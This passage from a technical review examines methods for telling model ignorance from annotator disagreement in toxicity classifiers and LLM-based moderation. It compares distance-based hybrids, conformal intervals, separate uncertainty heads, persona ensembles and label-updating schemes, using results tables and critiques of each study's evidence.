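Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the hybrid on five toxicity datasets with two pretrained language models, ELECTRA and BERT. They removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and added up the errors that remained at each step, so lower totals are better. Totals are comparable only for the same dataset and model.

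| | ELECTRA: softmax response | ELECTRA: distance | ELECTRA: hybrid | BERT: softmax response | BERT: distance | BERT: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 |
| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 | 72.9 | 94.0 | 70.5 |
| Twitter | 887.1 | 912.9 | 878.3 | 896.7 | 932.5 | 896.3 |
| ImplicitHate | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 | 441.4 | 426.3 | 416.2 |

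The hybrid had the lowest total in nine of the ten comparisons. But in all nine, its lead over the better of its two components was smaller than the standard deviation of its own total across five training runs. On ParaDetox, distance alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. There is stronger evidence that the hybrid limits the damage when one component fails. On Jigsaw with BERT, the density model's total was 223.8, three times that of the softmax response, while the hybrid built on it scored 74.5. Deep ensembles sometimes did better than the hybrid, but they added 400% to the running time, while the hybrid added less than 5%.

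On ImplicitHate with ELECTRA, the hybrid did slightly worse than the softmax response, and on Twitter with BERT the two performed almost the same. The Twitter test set consists of tweets with high annotator disagreement, and distance alone did worse than the softmax response there with both models. We would expect this if distance detects unfamiliar texts rather than disputed ones, but it isn't strong evidence because the "correct" label of a disputed tweet depends partly on chance.

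To find out why the hybrid sometimes failed, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell training texts from test texts by their representations. It could barely tell them apart on ParaDetox and ToxiGen, so training and test texts look alike there, but it did much better on ImplicitHate and Jigsaw. Across eight datasets, the hybrid gained less where this classifier did better, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The researchers conclude that the hybrid is unlikely to help when the test data have shifted, because most mistakes then involve unfamiliar texts, which distance alone detects.

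Their results don't fit this explanation well. If distance caught most of the mistakes on shifted data, distance alone should do well there, but on Jigsaw with BERT it was clearly worse than the softmax response. Elsewhere, they blame similar failures on ambiguous texts, which is nearly the opposite explanation. Whatever the reason, this is a problem for moderation, where new slurs and topics keep shifting the data.

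### Later tests of distance

*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) compared distance, the hybrid and several other methods on a different task, telling simple sentences from complex ones in several languages. On texts from the same source as the training data, distance was the most consistent method overall. The hybrid ranked errors well, but its scores matched error rates poorly. On texts from other sources, the distance-based methods became erratic, and discarding the predictions they rated most uncertain sometimes made the remaining ones worse. Monte Carlo dropout was more reliable there, though it took nearly four times as long as distance.

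Results on medical texts were also mixed. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, introduced a revised hybrid and scored each method on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding predictions at random. On a private set of outpatient records, distance alone scored −0.06, while the original hybrid with robust density estimation scored best, at 0.47. On two small datasets for detecting anxiety, distance alone beat every hybrid, but by less than the variation between runs. A moderation team would therefore have to test on its own data whether distance helps.

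Earlier distance scores did worse than trivial baselines on text generated by language models. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) got much better results by measuring each token's distance from the data at every layer of the network and training a regression to predict answer quality from those distances. But a regression trained on quality no longer measures only unfamiliarity, since an answer can be poor for many reasons.

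### Predicting how much annotators will disagree

The hybrid takes its aleatoric score from a classifier that never sees how the votes were divided. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained an output on the votes instead. They kept only the Civil Comments texts with at least ten annotators, which left about 316,000 of roughly two million for training. Their disagreement score is

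d = 1 − 2 |ā − 0.5|

where ā is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic. It equals twice the share in the minority, so a 95-to-5 vote scores 0.1, a 70-to-30 vote 0.6 and an even split 1. They preferred it to entropy, which bunches contested votes together near the top of the scale.

Their classifier is a DistilBERT model with two outputs, one predicting the majority label and the other predicting d. They added margins of error to the predictions of d using conformal prediction, a method that works with almost any model. On comments held out from training, they measured how far each predicted d was from the actual value. They then found the margin that covered 90% of those errors, about 0.32 in one version, and applied it to every new prediction. With that margin, a predicted d of 0.5 becomes an interval from 0.18 to 0.82.

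For the toxicity label, the method produces a set of labels instead of an interval. It picks a cutoff that the classifier's probability for the correct label reaches on about 90% of the set-aside comments. For a new comment, it keeps every label whose probability reaches the cutoff, which usually means one label if the comment is clear and both if it is doubtful. The system sends a comment to a moderator if both labels remain or if the upper end of the disagreement interval exceeds a limit the moderator chose.

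Conformal prediction guarantees that the sets and intervals contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, provided new comments come from the same mix as the set-aside ones. The guarantee doesn't apply to each kind of comment separately, so average coverage could be 90% with 92% for ordinary comments and only 20% for comments with a rare new slur. If the slur first appears after calibration, even the 90% average may not hold. In this experiment, selecting comments with ten or more annotators had already changed the mix, raising the toxic share from 8% to 39%.

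An interval from 0.18 to 0.82 means that between 9% and 41% of annotators may be in the minority, which ranges from near agreement to a close vote. Much of that width probably comes from having too few votes per comment. If a pool of annotators splits 70 to 30, the true score is 0.6, and the score from ten random votes misses it by 0.20 on average. The trained outputs missed the recorded scores by about 0.17 on average, over a mixture of comments, some of which had many more than ten votes. A wide interval therefore isn't a sign of thin training data. In the simplest version, the margin is the same for every comment anyway, so comparing the interval's upper end with a limit is the same as comparing the prediction with a lower limit.

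The second output raised the F1 score for toxicity classification slightly, from 71.6 to as much as 72.5. It made less difference to the moderators' workload. With the limit set to catch 85% of highly disputed comments, one version also flagged 56.2% of the others, compared with 56.4% for two separate models. Another version, set to catch 95%, cut false alarms from 79% to 43%, but its intervals contained the actual score only 79% of the time.

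Villate-Castillo and colleagues treat a prediction set that contains both labels as a sign of the model's own uncertainty. But keeping both labels correlated with annotator disagreement at about 0.28, so it also reflects some aleatoric uncertainty. The framework has no output that responds specifically to sparse data. For a new slur, the disagreement output has no annotator votes to learn from, so its prediction is as much an extrapolation as the toxicity score.

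### One head for votes and another for errors

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, train separate outputs for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their main model is a concept bottleneck, which first predicts intermediate concepts (for a restaurant review, the quality of the food or the service) and then derives the final label from them. Three small networks, or heads, take as input the representation from a DistilBERT encoder whose weights stay fixed during training. One head predicts the concepts, one estimates epistemic uncertainty and one estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

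The aleatoric head learns to predict the entropy of the annotators' votes on each concept:

L_ale = (1/C) Σ (σ_ale − H(votes))²

where C is the number of concepts and σ_ale is the head's output. The epistemic head learns to predict the size of the model's error:

L_epi = (1/C) Σ (σ_epi − φ(|p̂ − c|))² + β·D

Here p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept, c is its recorded label (0 or 1), and φ adds a small constant to the error and caps the result. The term D, weighted by β, keeps the model's range of plausible probabilities close to a default size. Training treats the error as a fixed number, so the model can't reduce this loss by changing p̂.

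The uncertainty heads share no weights, and another term in the loss pushes them to use different directions of the representation. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that with this design, neither head's loss changes the other head's weights. But in their main experiments, they also add a penalty equal to the squared correlation between the two estimates, and they acknowledge that it deliberately links the heads.

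They compared the model with a deep ensemble on HateXplain. They also published a run without the penalty.

| | Deep ensemble | Separate heads, with penalty | Separate heads, without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.1% | 72.4% | 57.5% |
| Correlation between the two estimates | 0.80 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Aleatoric estimate with annotator entropy | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Epistemic estimate with error | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

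With the penalty, the results seem to meet a moderation team's needs. The two estimates are nearly unrelated, each follows its target better than the ensemble's corresponding estimate does, and the classifier is no less accurate.

### Four routes for an uncertain message

If the two estimates really are separate, a team can use them to decide what to do with each prediction. Mukherjee and colleagues propose four routes:

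| | Low aleatoric estimate | High aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic estimate | Trust: accept the prediction | Review: send it to a person |
| High epistemic estimate | Data: collect more examples | Abstain, or escalate |

The coded insult belongs under "data" and the satire under "review". When an ensemble's estimates rise and fall together, most cases go under "trust" or "abstain" and few go under "data" or "review".

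The researchers tested the routes on ambiguous factual questions. The separate heads sent between 118 and 136 of the 500 cases to each route, while a method with strongly correlated estimates placed 79% under "trust" or "abstain". The nearly even spread, which the researchers count as a success, follows almost automatically from a low correlation. If half the cases are high on each scale and the scales are unrelated, each route gets about a quarter of the cases, so two columns of random numbers would produce a similar spread.

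Accuracy on each route is a better test. It was 76% for "trust", 66% for "data", 83% for "review" and 60% for "abstain". The low figure for "data" is consistent with the model lacking knowledge there. But predictions sent to "review" were right most often, so the aleatoric estimate doesn't justify review as a way to catch mistakes. Review can still make sense for harm, where a person may need to decide a contested case even if the classifier has correctly guessed the majority's view.

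*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) applies the same routes to restaurant reviews. Its method, Credence, estimates epistemic uncertainty from the variance between five heads and trains another head on annotator disagreement. Credence sent the one-word review "Disappointing." to a person and abstained on "Been there many times." It assigned a review that praised the lobster macaroni and condemned the service to the "data" route, because the model wrongly called the review negative although each opinion was clear. But people could reasonably disagree about the overall verdict of such a review, so more examples may not settle it.

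Credence splits the cases at the median of each estimate, so half the cases always count as high on that estimate, however much the model has learned. A working system would need fixed thresholds based on the cost of labels and of moderators' time.

### How separate the two heads are

The runs without the penalty show that two estimates can be nearly uncorrelated because neither contains much information. On HateXplain, the two estimates were still almost unrelated, but both followed their targets less well than the ensemble's estimates did. On restaurant reviews, their correlation was 0.12 to 0.23, far below the 0.79 of an ensemble, but the epistemic estimate's correlation with error was at most 0.03. Accuracy also dropped sharply on both datasets, so these runs probably differed from the main ones in more than the penalty, and we can't attribute the weaker estimates to its absence.

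Another of their experiments suggests that keeping the correlation low may make the estimates less accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues removed both the penalty and the step that makes the heads read different directions, and trained on the factual questions. The correlation between the estimates rose from 0.07 to 0.85, which they take as confirmation that the separate design matters. But the aleatoric estimate's correlation with the true ambiguity of the questions also rose, from 0.45 to 0.91. If models make more errors on ambiguous questions, two accurate estimates should be correlated, and removing that correlation would make at least one of them worse.

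The aleatoric head's training explains its result on HateXplain more simply than separation does. The head was trained on annotator entropy and scored by its correlation with annotator entropy on new posts, while the ensemble had no such training. Mukherjee and colleagues say that high correlations are expected on datasets of this kind. When they removed the aleatoric loss on restaurant reviews, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.25, but the epistemic and aleatoric estimates stayed nearly unrelated. Alies and colleagues had already found that a single classifier without separate heads learns far more about disagreement from vote shares than from majority labels.

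Even so, 0.68 is surprisingly high for posts with three votes each. In the earlier invented dataset, a perfect predictor reached only 0.48. Real posts may vary more, which would raise that ceiling. But Credence, with the same encoder and similar training, reached 0.41 against annotator disagreement on HateXplain, and the run without the penalty reached 0.19. The method can probably predict some disagreement about hate speech, but it is unclear how much.

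The epistemic head has a more basic problem, because its training target mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Like cross-entropy, expected error has an aleatoric and an epistemic part, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. For squared error and a yes-or-no label, the two parts add up to

p*(1 − p*) + (p̂ − p*)²

The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic, but the head trains on the whole error.

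If harm is the concept, the error |p̂ − c| is 0.5 for both the satire and the coded insult, because the classifier scores each at 0.5, and this holds whichever label the majority of annotators chose. The epistemic head would therefore get the same target for both messages, although the divergence from the label distribution is zero for the satire and 0.71 bits for the insult. Subtracting the expected aleatoric part from the error would help. One of the paper's proofs assumes this subtraction, but the published loss doesn't include it.

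The proof also assumes that errors and annotator entropy are roughly uncorrelated in the data. This isn't true of HateXplain, where the classifiers that Muhumuza and colleagues trained made far more errors on disputed posts. In their paper on Credence, Mukherjee and colleagues accept that both kinds of uncertainty contribute to mistakes near the boundary between labels.

An error-trained head also learns only from the training data, and the coded insult is a problem because it is missing from that data. The head can flag the insult only if it resembles training texts the classifier got wrong. A distance estimator at least needs no labelled examples of the insult.

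An epistemic estimate should also fall as the model sees more data. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the restaurant reviews and report that the gradient norm for the epistemic head fell from 0.687 to 0.646, which they call the signature of reducible uncertainty. A gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes with the head's weights. It can fall because the head fits its targets better, even if those targets come entirely from split votes. The norm also fell by only 6% with four times as much data, in a single series of runs. A direct test would add labelled examples of one kind of text, such as posts with a new slur, and check whether the epistemic estimate falls for other posts of that kind but stays the same for familiar, disputed posts.

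## Telling ignorance from disagreement when a language model judges harm

Some moderation teams don't train a classifier. They give a large language model a written policy and a message, and ask whether the message breaks the policy. A team that rents such a model can't retrain it five times, measure distances in its internal representation or attach a second output. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial interfaces often don't even provide the probabilities behind each word. The team can still ask the model how confident it is, repeat the question, split it into sub-questions, or have the model answer in several roles.

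The model's ignorance also takes a different form, because the team doesn't know what text it was trained on, and it may never have learned from the platform's annotators. It can therefore mispredict the label distribution because its training didn't cover a word, or because it applies the policy differently from the annotators.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Stated confidence can be informative when a question has one right answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated probabilities by squared error, where lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% every time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

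When a language model states its confidence that something is harmful, the number can mean how sure it is of the answer or what share of annotators it expects to agree. A classifier's score is ambiguous in the same way. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting a forecast of the annotators' votes: asking the model what share would choose a label, and asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Across 120 settings covering hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences, asking for the share tracked the variance of the votes better in 95% of settings. Repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority label. This makes sense, because a model that correctly expects a 60-to-40 split should give the majority label all ten times, and the count then shows no disagreement.

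On the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of social media posts, the best prompted model's predicted variance correlated at 0.46 with the variance of the annotators' votes. A much smaller model trained on vote shares reached 0.55. Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on the most contested texts. In the cases the researchers read where the two kinds of model diverged, the reasoning models usually made predictions as if every annotator would apply the guidelines the same way.

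Training can improve stated confidence too. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for stating a confidence that matched the split among five annotators. On offensive posts, the correlation between predicted and actual vote shares rose from 0.58 to 0.75, compared with 0.63 after ordinary training on majority labels. Part of that correlation comes from predicting the majority label correctly, so it only partly measures how well the model predicts disagreement.

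Even then, an answer of "50%" could mean either that the model predicts an even split, as with the satire from the moderation queue, or that it has no basis for a prediction, as with the coded insult.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let the model answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" as well as yes or no, to show why a case is uncertain. They call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and send those cases to a senior reviewer. They call the second epistemic and use it to prompt a policy update or retraining. These names are questionable because a team can often supply missing evidence, and a gap in the policy needs a new rule rather than more labels under the old one. Neither answer fits the coded insult, where the evidence and the definition are clear but the model hasn't learned the word.

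Bachar and colleagues combined these answers with stated confidence and word probabilities to predict the model's mistakes. For one model, this cut the estimated cost of errors and reviews on a set of moderation texts from $132 to $38. Leaving out the two extra answers raised costs for some models, so the answers help predict mistakes, but the savings don't show that the reasons given are correct.

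### Six narrower questions instead of one

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested sub-questions on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, with extra weight on disputed ones. A cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic. Six covered the dataset's narrower categories: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual content. The last three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

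If p is the model's probability that a comment is toxic, its own uncertainty is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest at p = 0.5. The alternative is the average entropy of the answers to the six category questions:

u = (1/6) Σ H(pₖ)

Yadav tested how well each score identified the quarter of comments that raters disagreed on most, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed comment scores higher than a randomly chosen other comment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.46, and the category questions had 0.75. Repeating the main question would have added little, because the answers varied by less than 0.01 between attempts.

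Part of the failure looks like poor calibration. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average agreed. For example, it gave 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. A team with some vote counts could correct the scale first and then treat corrected probabilities near 0.5 as a sign of disagreement. Yadav tried this correction to reduce costs, not to detect disagreement, so we can't tell how much of the category questions' advantage would remain.

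The choice of sub-questions matters a great deal. Uncertainty on questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets reached an AUROC of only 0.52, while every possible set of three category questions reached at least 0.67. On 7,599 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, the six category questions also fell to 0.52. Yadav suggests this is because categories of toxicity don't match what people disagree about in hate speech. This is plausible, and it would mean a team needs to know the sources of disagreement before it can write useful questions.

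The gains were also much smaller when Yadav compared several models on the same 435 comments. Two of the models, Perspective and one version of the open-source detector Detoxify, had been trained on Civil Comments.

| Model | AUROC, own uncertainty | AUROC, category questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap commercial model | 0.562 | 0.607 | +0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.582 | 0.663 | +0.082 |
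| Perspective | 0.748 | 0.681 | −0.067 |
| Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.645 | 0.605 | −0.040 |
| Detoxify, trained on Civil Comments | 0.773 | 0.741 | −0.033 |

For the commercial model, the advantage shrank from 0.29 to 0.045 only because the mix of comments changed. If a quarter of the 435 comments count as disputed, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gain of 0.045 could easily be chance. The category questions made all three specialised detectors worse. The two trained on this dataset were already the best at finding disputed comments, which fits the earlier evidence that human votes are the best source of information about disagreement.

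None of these tests measures ignorance. If the model mistakes the coded insult for an innocent word, it will confidently answer "no" to all six category questions, so their average entropy will be low.

### Why disputed comments aren't always the costly ones

Yadav also asked which comments a platform should send to a moderator to save money. In the main example, leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a moderator's review costs 0.5. If a share p of raters call a comment toxic, the expected costs are

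leave up: 5p  remove: 1 − p  review: 0.5

The automatic choice switches from leaving a comment up to removing it when p, the share of raters who object, reaches 1/6. At that point either choice has an expected loss of 0.83, and a review reduces it by 0.33. When raters are evenly split, removal and review both have an expected loss of 0.5, so a review gains nothing. With these losses, review is worthwhile only when between 10% and 50% of raters object.

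Here, selecting comments for review by the model's own uncertainty gave the lowest average cost across escalation rates, at 0.504, compared with 0.542 for selection by the category questions and 0.546 for random selection. But Yadav shows that this advantage was largely a coincidence, because a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of raters objecting, near the switching point of 17%. After the scale was corrected, selecting the comments with scores nearest the switching point also gave a cost of 0.504, while selecting those nearest 0.5 gave 0.554, slightly worse than random selection.

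The result depends on the penalties chosen. The category questions did better when the penalty for missing a toxic comment was only twice the penalty for a wrongful removal. The calculation also uses the share of raters who object as the probability that removal is right. A platform that wants people to decide contested satire, whatever the majority thinks, would set a higher penalty for deciding it automatically.

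### One model in five roles

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had one language model judge each of 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset five times. Each time, the prompt told it to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The model decided whether to keep or remove the comment and explained why. A second model turned each explanation into a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged the similarity of the ten pairs of explanations for each comment.

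They called the reasons similar if this average reached 0.72, a threshold they tuned on 200 other comments. The verdicts counted as agreeing if at least four of the five matched. That gives four states:

| Reasons | Verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |

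Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in comments on which the roles gave similar reasons but different verdicts. They suggest that the roles understand these comments the same way but weigh them differently, much like the annotators in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* who highlighted the same words but chose different labels. Human annotators disagreed most on the comments that split the roles this way.

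The four states identified the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement at an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the five verdicts, 0.64 for ten repeated answers from a single role, and 0.61 for one role's stated confidence. A classifier trained on human disagreement on 200 comments reached 0.73. The different roles mattered, because with five identical prompts the four states did no better than the similarity score alone.

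Much of the signal still comes from whether the verdicts agree. Average human disagreement was 0.38 when they agreed and 0.74 when they split. Among split verdicts, it ranged only from 0.73 to 0.81 depending on how similar the reasons were. Among matching verdicts, similar reasons went with more human disagreement, although Wawer and Chudziak consider this combination the best candidate for automatic decisions. There were only 41 such comments, so the difference may not be reliable, but it does not support deciding them automatically.

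The five prompted roles are also not a sample of annotators, so three votes out of five for removal don't imply that about 60% of annotators would remove the comment. Replacing the legal role with a second harm-focused one might have changed the vote without any change in public opinion. All five roles also use the same model, so if it can't recognize the coded insult, it will miss it in every role. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that language models understate how much people differ and that prompting them with personas has methodological limits. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary work on tutoring transcripts that agreement between labels depended more on the underlying model than on the expert persona in the prompt.

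The usual formula for ensembles can misclassify disagreement about values as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has five roles, of which three firmly choose "remove" and two firmly choose "keep". The average probability of "remove" is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Each role's verdict has zero entropy, so the mutual information is the full 0.97 bits, all of which is usually interpreted as epistemic. But if the roles differ because one puts safety first and another puts free speech first, more data won't resolve their disagreement. The formula gives the same result whether the roles disagree about values or are making different guesses.

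Wawer and Chudziak hoped that the model's written reasons could be used to distinguish ignorance from disagreement, but they concede that the model may produce them after the fact to justify a verdict. In one of their examples, the model judged the comment "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." It removed the comment in the harm and community roles and kept it in the free-expression and legal roles. The split could reflect a conflict of values or uncertainty about who "these people" are.

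Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three people label political texts using the same instructions. In the tasks where people agreed more often, disagreement between models, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, averaged 0.075 on texts that all three people labelled the same way and 0.250 on texts that divided them. An ensemble formula would count disagreement between confident models as epistemic uncertainty, but much of it here coincided with disagreement between people. In one task, clearer instructions raised agreement between people from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's α) and also raised agreement between people and most of the recent models.

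### Learning from labels how far to trust the judge

Lail doesn't rely on the model's own account of its doubt, and uses human labels to estimate how much its predictions are worth. The model, which he calls the judge, predicts the label distribution for a text. Call this prediction q. The starting belief about p* is a Dirichlet distribution centred on q, and each human label then adds 1 to the parameter for its answer:

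before any labels: Dir(λq)

after labels with counts c: Dir(λq + c)

The number λ measures trust in the judge in units of human labels, so if λ is 5, the judge's prediction counts as much as five human votes. A regression estimates λ from features such as the text's distance from labelled texts, how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and the judge's stated confidence. Evidential networks must estimate the amount of evidence from the text alone, whereas here the belief includes the actual number of labels.

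Suppose the judge predicts an even split for both the satire and the coded insult, and λ is 5. The team then buys ten labels for each. The annotators split five to five on whether the satire is harmful, but all ten call the insult harmful.

| | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either message, no labels: Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 1.00 bits | 0.87 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Satire, ten labels: Beta(7.5, 7.5) | 1.00 bits | 0.95 bits | 0.05 bits |
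| Coded insult, ten labels: Beta(12.5, 2.5) | 0.65 bits | 0.61 bits | 0.04 bits |

The labels reduce the epistemic part for both messages, but total uncertainty falls only for the insult. Before the labels arrive, the method can distinguish the two messages only if their λ values differ. If the insult's distance from labelled texts lowered its λ to 1, its epistemic part would start at 0.44 bits and the team would label it first. A confident misreading is harder to catch. If the judge gives the insult a 0.05 probability of harm and λ stays at 5, the insult's epistemic part is 0.08 bits, less than the satire's, so the team would label the satire first.

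Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true odds he knew. The judge read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to nearly complete. Up to ten actual rolls served as labels. Lail used the entropy of a die's true odds to represent disagreement, and measured error as the distance between the estimated and true odds.

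The two estimates separated well. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with error, while the epistemic estimate had correlations of 0.08 with disagreement and 0.66 with error. As rolls accumulated, the epistemic estimate fell by almost three quarters and the aleatoric one hardly changed. But the regression had information on how informative each die's description was, and a moderation team has no such guide to how much a model has learned about a new slur. Total entropy also had a correlation of 0.57 with error, so separating the two estimates helped only a little in finding mistakes.

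The judge's stated confidence was not a useful measure of how well it knew the odds of the dice. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was nearly complete and the predictions were almost perfect. Perhaps the judge was reporting its confidence that equal odds were the best guess for an unknown die, rather than its confidence that it knew the actual odds.

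The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail set aside half of these labels for scoring and gave the method up to ten labels per pair. He then used each ranking rule to choose a tenth of the pairs to receive more labels, and measured how much the extra labels reduced the error.

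| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic part (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total entropy, which did no better than choosing at random. But starting with the pairs that had the fewest labels worked almost as well (a difference of 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1). The regression gave nearly the same λ, about five labels, for every pair, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail had also planned to test a different score, the expected gain from one more label, but its advantage over total entropy was inconclusive. The 83% comes from an additional comparison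 among several rules, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

Neither test used harm labels. The dice test shows that the method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty when there is a reliable indicator of the judge's knowledge, and the ChaosNLI test shows that keeping track of label counts is useful. Lail says that a proper test needs texts that vary widely in how familiar they are to the judge, with many votes on each, and that no public dataset has both. For harm, DICES has enough votes per conversation, but someone would still have to establish which conversations are unfamiliar to the judge.

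## Experiments that test whether the two estimates separate

Researchers usually check an aleatoric estimate against annotators' votes and an epistemic estimate against errors or unfamiliar inputs. Passing both checks doesn't show that the estimates are separate. A classifier that reported its total uncertainty under both names could also pass, because total uncertainty tends to be higher for disputed texts and for unfamiliar ones. A valid test changes one source of uncertainty, holds the other fixed, and checks that only the matching estimate changes.

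### Why correlation isn't enough

de Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification*, set two conditions for an aleatoric estimate. It must rise with the true aleatoric uncertainty, Uₐ. It must also be unrelated to the true epistemic uncertainty, Uₑ, whenever Uₐ and Uₑ are themselves unrelated. Total uncertainty, Uₐ + Uₑ, meets the first condition but not the second, because

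Cov(Uₐ + Uₑ, Uₑ) = Cov(Uₐ, Uₑ) + Var(Uₑ)

The variance on the right is the leak, and it remains even when the covariance between the true quantities is zero.

The correlation between the two estimates can't replace this test. It can be low because the estimates contain little information, as happened with the separate heads trained on HateXplain without a correlation penalty. It can also be high when both estimates are accurate, if the rare cases are often the contested ones. For example, a fifth of the comments in a test set might concern a small minority that the training data hardly mention, with annotators split on half of those comments but on only a tenth of the rest. An estimate that perfectly marked the rare comments and one that perfectly marked the contested comments would then have a correlation of 0.42.

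### Nineteen methods on photographs

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the first large comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, evidential networks and Mahalanobis distance, and tested nearly all of them on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Twelve of the methods produce several predictions or a second-order distribution, so the usual entropy formula can split their uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

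Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since ambiguous photographs are also underrepresented in ImageNet. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated each method's epistemic estimate with the entropy of human votes on the photographs. None of these results was above 0.45, so they attribute the rest of the correlation between the two estimates to the formulas. But the votes are noisy, and almost no estimate of any kind had a correlation above 0.46 with them. The 0.45 limit may therefore reflect that noise, and the unavoidable part could be larger.

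They have better evidence from testing each estimate on the other's task. To test how well the estimates detect unfamiliar inputs, they mixed clean photographs with an equal number of photographs corrupted strongly enough to cut accuracy by 27%. With almost every method, the aleatoric estimate was better than the epistemic one at picking out the corrupted photographs. The epistemic estimates followed human disagreement about clean photographs notably well. The corruption results are hard to interpret, though, because, as de Jong and colleagues point out, a network can learn from its training data that blurry pictures are hard to label, in which case a higher aleatoric estimate for a blurry picture is correct.

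One pair of estimates did separate. Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction had a correlation of only 0.15. The distance was the best detector of corrupted photographs and had no correlation with human disagreement, while the entropy followed disagreement about as well as anything else. This supports using separate estimators, but the researchers had tuned the distance method on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and a moderation team can't tune a detector on slurs that nobody has used yet. When the researchers made the corruptions one step stronger, ensembles did better than the distance method, and at the two strongest levels it did worse than an ordinary network.

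### Changing the training data on purpose

De Jong and colleagues manipulated the training data directly, so that an accidental overlap between rare and ambiguous cases couldn't explain the results. They ran three experiments:

1. They trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic estimate should fall as the data grow, and the aleatoric one should stay the same.
2. They shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples, in the training and test sets separately. The aleatoric estimate should rise, and the epistemic one should barely move.
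3. They removed one class from the training data and looked at the estimates for test examples from that class. Only the epistemic estimate should be able to distinguish them from familiar examples.

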